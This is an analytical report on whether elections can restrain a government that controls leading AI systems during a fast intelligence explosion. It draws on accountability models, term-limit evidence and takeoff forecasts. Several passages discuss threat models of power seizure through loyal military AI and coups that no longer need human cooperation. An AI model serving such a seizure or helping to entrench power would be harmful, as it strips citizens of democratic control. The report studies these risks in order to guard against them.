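# Whether elections can constrain a government during a fast AI takeoff

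## Elections as a check on government, and what a fast AI takeoff is

Elections let the citizens of a democracy choose a government and later decide whether to keep or replace it. Most democracies hold national elections every two to five years. AI systems may at some point go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that. The government in office would then make unusually important decisions before voters could respond to them. This report is about whether voters could still constrain that government. The hardest case is a government that itself controls the most capable AI systems.

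Political scientists call the hold that voters have on a government "accountability". In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter of a book first printed in 1999, Fearon (2012) writes that one person is accountable to another if both understand that she must act on his behalf, and if some formal or informal rule lets him reward or punish her for how she does it. An employee is accountable to an employer in this sense, and an elected government is accountable to its electorate, though an electorate consists of many people who want different things.

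Voters can use an election to punish a government that has behaved badly by voting it out, which is called sanctioning. They can also use it to choose the better future leader, whatever the government deserves for its past conduct, which is called selection. Mansbridge's *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* describes a pure case of selection, in which the representative already wants what the voters want and nobody has to threaten her. Mansbridge holds that voters in real elections always have a mix of the two motives.

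Anticipation is when a government restrains itself now because it expects voters to judge it later. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (2012), in *Elections and Representation*, from the same 1999 book, describe governments that choose policies based on how they expect citizens to rate them at the next election. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, distinguishes this "anticipatory" representation from the older idea that a politician keeps the promises of the last campaign. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes also doubt how well any of this works, since politicians have goals of their own and do things that citizens cannot observe, or can observe only with effort or expense.

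Sanctioning, selection and anticipation operate at different times, which matters a good deal in a fast takeoff. Sanctioning happens only when people vote. Selection affects decisions throughout the term, including ones nobody foresaw, but how well it works depends on the qualities voters had in mind when they chose. Chris McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) that AI played no part in the 2024 US presidential election, so voters were hardly selecting for judgement about AI that year. Anticipation can constrain a government every day of its term, provided the government believes that the election will take place and that it could lose.

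*The Perils of Presidentialism* (Linz, 1990) describes democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for a limited time, because voters can hold their rulers to account and replace them at regular intervals. The time limit protects the losers, who can tolerate a bad government because they only have to outlast it. But this protection rests on the seldom stated assumption that one term is too short for a government to do much that its successors can't undo. Wars have always strained that assumption, and a takeoff that packed decades of technical change into one term would strain it much further.

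### Fast and gradual takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, breaks the process into two steps. AI systems become good enough to work as researchers, and a company then runs a great many of them at once. The paper estimates that a single leading developer's computing power today could sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level with the computing needs of today's systems. That workforce then builds better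 systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The loop could be fast because a company can put improved software to work almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field uses up its easy ones. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. They cite estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, based on limited data from three subfields of AI research. Values in that range would mean a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed progress. Other limits might slow it, since experiments use computing power, some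 tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more however capable the system that planned it.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months, or at most a year or two. In a gradual takeoff, the same rise takes many years, perhaps decades. Neither had begun by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from such automation were still smaller than an intelligence explosion would require, though probably getting close.

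In a gradual takeoff, people can watch systems that fall a little short of human ability, argue about them, pass laws, vote, and find out which laws were mistakes. In a fast one, much of the public might still think advanced AI is far off when it arrives. Some descriptions fall in between. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that decades of development could fit into a few years. That is long enough for an election in most countries, but probably not for voters to judge one round of decisions before the next begins.

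Not everyone accepts that a fast takeoff is possible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes Good's claim, arguing that disruptive innovation depends on empirical investigation, which takes time regardless of intelligence. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society longer to respond. The speed also depends partly on policy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to slow the fastest phase, including regulation and a comfortable lead for one country or alliance, which could then proceed carefully. It also considers starting earlier, so that the change spreads over a longer period. However, the governments that voters are supposed to check would largely be the ones choosing among these options.

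### A government that holds the leading AI project

The leading AI project is the organisation with the most capable AI systems, whether a state programme or a company that the state can direct. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work) by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that officials would come to see the technology as militarily decisive and refuse to leave it to startups. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to pay for the chips and power.

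Aschenbrenner did not think this had to mean nationalisation. The Defense Department might deal with AI labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing more or less "voluntarily" to merge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also allows for either a full national project or a softer version. A government could buy part of a company and perhaps gain a board seat or a veto. It could also own nothing and control private labs through licences, secrecy rules or orders to supply the state. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that a government project which monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models. The legal form matters less for elections than whether officials can decide what the project builds, who may use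 it and whose instructions the systems follow.

In late 2026 the leading US AI projects, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were still in the private sector. Chan and colleagues treat them as such, and want governments to consider rules that would at least let officials see how far the companies have automated their own research.

Aschenbrenner thought democracy would be safer with a government AI project than without one. He wrote that a private chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, whereas the constitution, the courts and the habits of the armed forces have restrained that government for centuries, even though the military could already seize power. One of his examples is generals refusing illegal orders, but a refusal only restrains a ruler who needs the person refusing. Aschenbrenner himself remarks in a footnote that an executive plotting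 a coup would not need the cooperation of lab employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of an official in charge of a state project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise concludes that a system that gives a state a decisive advantage over other states also upsets the balance of power at home, and that liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control.

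*The Project* notes in another footnote that neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner would rather not repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Voters are in a worse position than senators, because they cannot reward or punish a government for a programme they have never heard of.

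### The argument in four premises

The case that elections would fail to constrain a government during a fast takeoff comes down to four claims.

1. The decisive choices fall between elections. The government settles who controls the new systems, and what they may do, before the next vote.
2. A successor cannot undo those choices. Even if the government loses, the winner inherits arrangements that it has no practical means of reversing.
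3. The government does not fear the next vote, either because voters lack the information to judge it or because it has gained an advantage that it expects to carry it through.
4. The government may delay the vote, distort it or disobey the result.

Voters can influence a decision even if they cannot prevent it and the next leader cannot reverse it, because the leader making it may anticipate how they will vote. Suppose a president takes office for four years with no national vote in between. A takeoff begins eighteen months into her term and lasts a year. Halfway through it, she considers putting the army's new AI systems under a command that answers only to her. Voters cannot stop her, and a successor might find the arrangement impossible to dismantle. But she will face an election about a year and a half after the takeoff ends. If she expects voters to learn what she did and vote her out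 for it, she has a reason to leave the command structure as it is.

Early timing and irreversibility stop voters from correcting a decision, but not from deterring it. Deterrence also fails only if the president has little to fear from the vote. The project may be secret, or so technical that nobody outside it can tell a reckless decision from a prudent one. AI may have made the country rich in time for the vote, a foreign threat may have rallied people behind her, or her party may have far better tools of persuasion than the opposition. The decision may itself secure her position, since a leader who personally commands the army's AI systems has less reason to worry about what voters think of how she gained that command. Political scientists have modelled and measured how strong the fear of a vote is under ordinary conditions, and the argument depends largely on whether that fear would persist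 during a takeoff.

If only the first three claims hold, voters fail to influence the most important decisions, but the government still leaves when it loses. The fourth claim, that it might not leave, makes the conclusion much worse. It also weakens deterrence from the start, because a government that expects to be able to ignore a defeat has no reason to avoid one. Chan and colleagues point out that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize or consolidate power. Each of the four claims can be partly true of a country. For example, a successor might reverse only some decisions, and a government might fear the vote only a little.

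### Who has raised the worry, and who disagrees

In a December 2025 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it is not clear they will carry over to a world in which a few people command vast AI workforces. The newsletter version of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about institutions generally, and adds that some remedies, such as power-sharing agreements, are feasible only before the explosion starts.

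In the scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi for a country like the United States, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer better state handouts, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This scenario has more to do with what voters know and whom they can choose than with when the election is held, and it could also happen in a gradual takeoff. The interview also covers a cruder and more abrupt possibility, in which a head of state puts personally loyal AI into the military and then cancels elections.

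The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House official Alex Pascal have written that AGI "could finish democracy once and for all". In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they first object that a few people at a few companies are making a choice that belongs to everyone. Voters cannot dismiss a company's board, so the board is not accountable to them on Fearon's definition. Lazar and Pascal also worry that people will hand governing over to AI because it does the work better, starting with particular rules and agencies and ending with the choice of priorities. They expect the pressure to do this to grow as problems arise faster than people can deal with them. Elections could then be honest and held on time but still settle very little, because the winners would no longer be making the decisions.

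McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes nearly the opposite view. He expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election and thinks public pressure will force Washington to regulate. He cites polling in which 26% of voters feel positive about AI and 46% negative, as well as the more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025. If he is right, politicians who anticipate the backlash have reason to change course before anyone votes.

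But people who dislike AI may not vote on that basis, and McGuire acknowledges that AI was missing from Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to Americans. He also reports that AI capabilities double about every four months, which by his estimate would make the best models some 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. The vote he is counting on could therefore come after many of the decisions it is supposed to influence. Hadshar told Qureshi that the situation was not hopeless. AI tools that help large numbers of people coordinate might let a majority push for its interests faster than it ever has, although people planning a coup could use the same tools.

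## How the prospect of an election restrains a government

In the 1970s, economists began to model politicians' fear of losing office, treating a politician much like an employee whose boss can do nothing except fire him. The models are simple, but they show what the fear depends on, and a fast takeoff would change most of those things.

### The models of Barro and Ferejohn

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) assumes that all voters want the same level of public spending, while the politician in charge profits from higher spending. The politician can overpay contractors, who repay him with campaign contributions, business for his law firm or the promise of a job. Barro calls these rewards "political income". If nothing restrained him, the politician would spend more than the voters want.

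The voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and replacing him if he exceeds it. He can exceed it, take the largest possible political income this term and then go back to an ordinary job, or he can stay under it, earn less now and get another term. He stays under it when the income he gives up this term is smaller than what he would lose next term by being out of office, after discounting for the wait.

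Voters therefore can't set the ceiling as low as they like, because if it is too low, the politician gives up on re-election and takes everything. The best they can do is set it where he only just prefers to stay in office, which leaves him some of the proceeds. If his salary equals his ordinary pay and he discounts the future at 5% a year, a rate Barro uses in his illustrations, he keeps about 18% of the maximum political income with four-year terms and about 10% with two-year terms. A politician who discounted the future at 50% a year, perhaps because he expected AI to have transformed the country by his next term, would keep about 86% with four-year terms.

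In Barro's model, voters can see what the politician spends, and the politician cannot influence when or how elections take place. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) drops the first assumption. Its voters see only how well they are doing, which depends on the incumbent's effort multiplied by luck. The incumbent sees how lucky he is before deciding how hard to work, and voters re-elect him if the result reaches a cut-off. He does just enough to reach it if conditions are good enough, and otherwise makes no effort and accepts defeat. In Ferejohn's worked case, where luck can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the incumbent gives up half the time.

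Voters can demand more of politicians when office is worth more and when politicians are patient, but less when a defeated party expects to return soon, as in a two-party system. Ferejohn thought that voters should apply the same standard for re-election every term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in his solution. Voters do better by starting with a strict standard and relaxing it over time, because this gets more effort out of the politician early on.

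Ferejohn's model is least encouraging when voters care only about their own share of what the government provides. The incumbent needs just a majority, so he rewards the voters who ask for least. Each voter then has a reason to ask for less than the others, until they all settle for nothing. Voters can restrain the government only if they agree to judge it by how the whole country is doing. A government that could decide who received the income from advanced AI would be well placed to divide voters like this.

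### Whether voters punish or choose

Fearon doubts that voters would carry out the threat that both models rely on. The candidates in these models are interchangeable, so voters lose nothing by punishing the incumbent. Real candidates differ, so voters who look ahead will care more about selecting a good candidate than about sanctioning the incumbent, and an incumbent who knows this has less to fear. *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints* (Meirowitz 2003) quotes Fearon as expecting selection to dominate when voters believe they can hardly observe or interpret what politicians do and when candidates also differ in ways that voters can partly detect. The first condition would almost certainly hold for a secret AI project.

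But selection can restrain a leader too. If voters treat conduct as evidence of character, a bad leader has a reason to imitate a good one until she has been re-elected. In *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) estimated how often this happens among US governors limited to two terms, using approval ratings to measure performance. They classed 52% of governors as "good", meaning they would work hard in any case. The chance of a second term led 27% of the others to work hard in their first. Voters' welfare was 4.2% higher than under a one-term limit. About two-thirds of the gain came from better behaviour and the rest from better selection.

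These effects are real but modest, and better information alone would not increase them much. Aruoba and colleagues calculated that even if voters could see exactly how hard a governor worked, only 42% of bad governors would work hard. Election results also depend on events unrelated to performance, which in their estimates favour the incumbent on average. All the bad governors worked hard only when the researchers also removed this element of chance.

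Meirowitz disagrees with Fearon's view that voters should give up on controlling the government. In his model the public wants two things, such as privacy and security, and only the governing party knows how much of one it must sacrifice for the other. Voters can still partly control both parties, and this serves them better than always electing the party they prefer. But if voters also don't know how much the government has to work with in total, they lose all control unless they make re-election partly random. A government with a secret AI project might be in this position, because only it would know how capable its systems were and how much speed it would have to give up for safety.

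### The restraint condition

Much of this reasoning fits into one inequality. A leader forgoes an abuse of power if

(p1 − p2) × d × V ≥ G

where G is what the abuse is worth to her and V is the value of staying in office. The discount for waiting is d, p1 is her chance of re-election if she holds back, and p2 is her chance if she goes ahead. Barro's politician is the special case in which p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, because his voters see everything and always keep their word.

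Suppose p1 is 0.6, p2 is 0.2, V is 10 and d is 0.9. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 10, or 3.6, so the election deters abuses worth up to 3.6. If some advantage raises p2 to 0.5, the left side falls to 0.9. A leader would then gain on balance from an abuse worth 2, even with an even chance of defeat after committing it.

Restraint depends on the gap between p1 and p2, so a popular government can be just as restrained as an unpopular one. An economic boom that added 0.3 to both would leave the result at 3.6. It is therefore hard to infer much about restraint from re-election rates. *Research Explores How Voter Capacity Shapes Democratic Outcomes* (Sulots, 2026) reports on a seminar by Miriam Golden, who found that incumbents win re-election more often in richer democracies and that models like Ferejohn's do not explain why.

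An electoral advantage that comes from the abuse itself is more dangerous than general popularity, because it raises only p2. If taking personal control of AI systems for persuasion and surveillance raised p2 to 0.9, the left side would become −2.7. The election would then reward the abuse, and the leader might commit it even if it harmed her in other ways.

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. The numbers are only illustrative.

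| Feature of the takeoff | Change in the example | Largest abuse that the vote deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, d = 0.9, V = 10 | 3.6 |
| Voters never learn of the abuse | p2 rises to 0.6 | None |
| The abuse gives the leader better tools of persuasion | p2 rises to 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rapid growth or a foreign threat makes almost any incumbent popular | p1 rises to 0.95 and p2 to 0.8 | 1.35 |
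| The leader doubts that her office will matter after the takeoff | d falls to 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Office brings command of far more capable AI | V rises to 20 | 7.2 |
| The abuse gives her an even chance of staying on if she loses | p2 rises to 0.6, counting any way of keeping power | None |

A larger V strengthens restraint, and Barro makes a similar point in a footnote. When the rewards of office are growing, a politician loses more if he is defeated, so voters have more control over him now. A president who expected superhuman AI to arrive in her second term would have a strong reason not to lose that term through misconduct in her first.

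But G would probably rise as well. An abuse that kept her in power permanently would be worth at least as much to her as winning the next election, because it would give her that term and every later one. The left side can't exceed the value of winning that election, even if p1 is 1 and p2 is 0. So no election can deter a leader who is certain that a permanent seizure of power would succeed. She might still hold back because she feared it would fail or thought it wrong. Whether it would fail depends largely on whether a defeated government can refuse to leave. Elections are better at deterring smaller abuses, including the early steps towards a seizure of power, if voters recognise them as such.

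### Leaders who cannot run again

A leader in her last permitted term has a p1 and a p2 of zero, so the condition fails for any abuse that would benefit her. Barro finds no way to control such a politician inside his model. Ferejohn points out that the problem extends to earlier terms. If voters know which term will be the last, they won't re-elect anyone to it, so the politician has nothing to lose in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term. This problem currently applies in the United States, where the constitution lets nobody be elected president more than twice and Donald Trump, the president in October 2026, has already been elected twice.

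*Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could not run again because of a term limit with those who could. Taxes, spending and other policies changed when governors could not run again, but only when they were Democrats. This produced a fiscal cycle in states with term limits, and the paper also found that state income was lower during terms when the governor could not run again.

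Corruption gives a more direct measure of abuse. Mayors in Brazil can serve only two terms in a row, and a federal programme picks municipalities by lottery and audits how they spend federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used these audits to compare first-term and second-term mayors. Mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% less. Second-term mayors might differ in other ways, having already won twice, so Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election. Aruoba and colleagues explain that this comparison accounts for selection and suggests that the difference in corruption was largely due to incentives.

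Aruoba and colleagues made a similar comparison using governors' approval ratings. Across all governors, they found no significant difference between first and second terms. Among those who won re-election, ratings were 5 to 6 points higher in the first term in the monthly and yearly data, though not when averaged over whole terms. Second-term governors have less reason to fear voters, but they have all won re-election, which some first-term governors will fail to do, and these two effects can offset each other in the overall average. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can help voters. The limit makes office less valuable, so first-term politicians are more willing to act on their real preferences, and voters can then remove those whose preferences they don't share. This is less reassuring if a leader made no serious decisions about AI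 in her first term from which voters could learn her preferences.

Corruption and taxes matter to most voters, whereas AI may not decide many votes. But List and Sturm (2006) found that US states' policies on the environment, another secondary issue, also differed according to whether the governor could run again. They describe a common scepticism about whether elections affect such issues, since voters may find it sensible to stay uninformed about them. However, a government can have reason to fear a fairly small group if its members care enough about one issue to change their votes over it.

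A last-term leader may still want her party to win. Suppose she values its victory at 3, compared with 10 for her own. With the other numbers from the original example unchanged, the election deters abuses worth up to about 1.1, less than a third of the earlier figure. Parties also last longer than politicians, and Barro suggests that they can discipline a departing leader by offering a later appointment in return for good conduct. A president who already has wealth and the highest office may not be strongly motivated by such an offer.

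The evidence from governors suggests that voters do punish the party. In Besley and Case's 1993 working paper, Democrats appeared to do worse at the polls after a term in which a Democratic governor could not run again. That gave the party a reason to restrain its governors, but the governors changed their policies anyway. The differences in behaviour that these studies found among governors and mayors already reflect any concern they had for their parties and possible successors, so that concern only partly makes up for losing the prospect of re-election.

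Some leaders care more about how history will remember them than about re-election. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole model politicians who want to leave a legacy as well as hold office. The desire for a legacy can restrain a leader whom voters can no longer punish. It could also make her reckless, if she wants to be remembered for building superintelligence before her term ends. Maskin and Tirole remark that the "great things" a politician does may be favours for an interest group that will later reward her.

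### Presidents, law and politics

If elections restrain leaders so unevenly, other restraints matter too. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that politics restrains American presidents far more than the law does. Their main cases are the responses to the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In both, they argue, Congress and the courts knew less than the executive and acted after it, and Congress handed over broad powers. But the presidents still needed the public to trust their motives, which limited what they could do. A president can earn that trust by giving up some freedom of action, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent commission examine her decisions.

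A fast takeoff resembles the emergencies that Posner and Vermeule describe, in which the executive knows more than anyone else and has to act quickly. If they are right, statutes about AI might do little to stop a determined president, and restraint would depend almost entirely on how much she needed public support. That political check is only as strong as the gap between p1 and p2, plus whatever she loses between elections when the public turns against her. Posner and Vermeule would expect her to reveal something about the AI project voluntarily, since a leader with good motives gains from proving that she has them.

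Critics reply that law and politics can't be separated so neatly. Richard Pildes argues in *Law and the President* (2012) that officials and the public expect presidents to obey the law, so breaking it has a political cost. Even if a president obeys only to avoid that cost, the law has still changed what she does. Aziz Huq argues in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012) that Posner and Vermeule underrate the other branches, and that political pressure often works through legal institutions. For example, President Obama ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay in his first week in office, but Congress barred the use of public money to move detainees to the United States, and the prison was still open when he left.

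The critics' view seems more persuasive for decisions about AI, because most voters cannot tell whether a command structure for military AI is dangerous. They can more easily understand that a law required the president to notify Congress and that she didn't. A clear rule thus lowers p2 by turning a technical dispute into an accusation that voters can judge, even if no court enforces the rule. But Congress would have to pass it before the takeoff, and somebody would have to find out that the president had broken it.

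Political restraint also depends on law in a more basic way, because voters can punish a president at the polls only if election rules bind her. Barro could assume that they do in his model, and Posner and Vermeule rely on the same assumption.

### How elections can make decisions worse

A leader who wants re-election has a reason to do what is good for voters, but she may instead do what they currently believe is good for them, against her own better judgement. Political scientists call this pandering. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) models a leader who can choose a popular or an unpopular policy and knows more than the voters about which is right. Meirowitz notes that this leader wants exactly what the voters want. She panders anyway, because she has to convince them that she is competent.

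Suppose voters think there is a 70% chance that the popular policy is right. A competent leader always knows the right answer, while a mediocre one has evidence that is correct 80% of the time. Voters think the incumbent is equally likely to be either. If both kinds of leader follow their evidence, the competent one chooses the popular policy 70% of the time and the mediocre one 62%. Voters therefore put the chance that the incumbent is competent at 53% if she chooses the popular policy and 44% if she chooses the unpopular one.

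When a mediocre leader's evidence favours the unpopular policy, she has a 63% chance of being right. In a close race, however, choosing the popular policy could decide the result, which gives her a reason to pander by ignoring her evidence. She can't do this every time, because voters would then regard an unpopular choice as proof of competence. She gains most from pandering when the race is close and voters are unlikely to find out before the election whether the policy worked. A leader who is far ahead, or who expects voters to find out in time, is free to follow her evidence.

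Voters in a takeoff might want the government to go faster or to slow down. If they feared job losses more than misaligned AI, a government might ban some visible product and leave its own research project alone. If new medicines impressed them, it might rush to release the next system before the vote. For example, a president might be eight weeks from an election when her advisers ask for three more months to test a system. Releasing it early would bring her good news during the campaign, while any harm might appear only after she had won. Holding back would lower her chances of winning, so p1 would be below p2 and the election would push her towards the riskier choice.

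An incumbent who sincerely thinks her opponent would manage the takeoff worse can tell herself that a slightly premature release is justified if it keeps the project in safer hands. Her opponent can use the same reasoning to promise voters something even faster.

Maskin and Tirole compare decisions made by referendum, by a politician who must seek re-election, and by a "judge", meaning an official voters can't remove. A judge has no reason to pander, which is a considerable advantage when voters know little about a question and learn slowly whether the decision was right, as they might with the testing of AI systems. But a judge with bad aims also has no reason to hide or moderate them, so it would be dangerous to give a judge command of the systems. A country could give an independent body the power to delay an unsafe release while leaving command of the AI project with people voters can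 remove.

The time left before the election also matters. Ferejohn mentions earlier research on governments that behave differently in election years because voters have short memories. In a fast takeoff, a reckless decision early in the term might cause visible harm within months, which would give the government a strong reason to be careful. The same decision a few weeks before the vote would carry much less political risk, although the systems would probably be more dangerous by then.

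## Whether an election or a removal vote comes in time

The argument's first premise is that the government makes the decisive choices after one election and before the next. This depends on how long a takeoff lasts and when in the electoral calendar it falls. Many countries can also remove a government without waiting for an election, occasionally within days.

### How long a takeoff might last

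*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. During 2027, the company's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this roughly their median guess and think the rise could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. It might therefore take anywhere from ten weeks, which would fit within one election campaign, to five years, which is longer than a presidential term.

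The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the story, has since rebuilt the calculations. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. First, AI systems become an "automated coder", able to do all of a leading project's programming. They then match the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, they improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, which here means being twice as far ahead of the best humans as those humans are ahead of the median professional, at almost every cognitive task.

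Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, matters so much because experiments use computing power. A project with unlimited programmers and a fixed number of chips can speed up only by choosing better experiments, and good ideas get harder to find as research advances. Taste doesn't improve quickly enough to offset that growing difficulty under the median settings of Eli Lifland, who helped build the model. Each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

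Lifland adjusted the results by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and manufacture chips. He gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more. All these figures start from the automation of coding, before AI matches people at everything else, so the rise from human-level to far superhuman AI would take only part of that time.

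The AI Futures Project says its own model emphasizes taste, while Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, concentrates on how quickly researchers have learned to get the same performance from less computing power. Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

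William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI research effort matches the human total, a century of technological progress would probably take less than a decade, and decades of it might take years or even months. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They calculate that AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it drew level, if current trends lasted that long. At ten times the usual pace, one presidential term would contain forty years of change. In the forty years after Eisenhower's first election, Americans voted for a president ten more times, the last time electing Clinton.

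MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare this acceleration to a century in which technology advanced normally but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think "rigid schedules" could lag behind, and elections are a clear example.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

These forecasts depend on AI systems becoming useful enough in AI research to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how useful AI systems would have to be for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same.

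Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how quickly researchers discover new ones, usually by making the remaining discoveries harder. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which helps with the next discoveries. Progress accelerates by itself if

(direct effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1

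Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 1% more capable. If the more capable AI then raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If it raises the rate by 0.7%, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. They estimated that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise productivity in AI research by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use. The best models have recently gained roughly fifteen points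 a year. Compounded over fifteen points, productivity would rise about 3.6-fold at 9% a point and about eightfold at 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and because the 9% has been rising, they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% applies to a period when people still did much of the work, so it doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research, which concern a time when AI does all of it.

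The limits that Chan and colleagues mention, such as research tasks that are hard to automate, could keep progress below the threshold or bring it back down later. Electricity or investment might also limit how much more computing power companies can add. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving an algorithm's score on a test, from broad ones that affect the economy. A project could speed up its progress on narrow capabilities without changing much outside the laboratory. Even if AI could replace human researchers, politics and regulation might delay its use.

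Slow deployment would give voters more time, but perhaps less than it seems. New technologies usually spread slowly because millions of firms and households must each decide to adopt them. But a government that directs the leading AI project can simply order its own intelligence agencies or cyber command to use the AI. These uses matter most for its hold on power, and they need few new factories. Robots and weapons would take longer. In *AI 2027*, factories need several months to start producing robots in large numbers, even with superintelligent managers supervising every step.

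Even without a fast takeoff, the voters who elect a Congress in November 2026 are dealing with a very different technology from the one that existed when they last chose a president, in November 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best score on its capabilities index at 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 142.3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The best score rose by about 25 points in those last 21 months, compared with 16.5 in the previous 21, although a point may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

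### The chance that an election falls inside a takeoff

If a takeoff lasts d months and a country holds an election every T months, the takeoff includes an election only if it starts during the d months before one. (Here d is a length of time, not the discount for waiting, as it was in the earlier inequality.) If the takeoff is equally likely to start at any time, the probability that it includes an election is d/T, or 1 if d is at least T.

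| Length of takeoff | Vote every two years | Vote every four years | Vote every five years | US presidential election and inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 7% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 months | Certain | 50% | 40% | 45% |

The last column allows for the two and a half months between a US presidential election in early November and the inauguration on 20 January. A six-month takeoff includes both only if it starts in the three and a half months before the election, which is about 7% of the 48 months between elections. A defeated president would still control the AI project until the inauguration, over 40% of the takeoff, with no further election to fear. In Britain there is almost no gap, because a new prime minister usually takes office the day after the vote.

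Lifland's forecast allows an estimate of how often the first premise would hold in the United States. The chance that a takeoff includes a presidential election is at most 25% if it lasts less than a year, 25% to 75% if it lasts one to three years, and at least 75% if it lasts longer. Weighting these chances by his probabilities for each takeoff length gives an overall chance of 38% to 70%. The premise therefore describes the fastest 30% of takeoffs well but not takeoffs in general, since many would be slow enough to include at least one presidential election.

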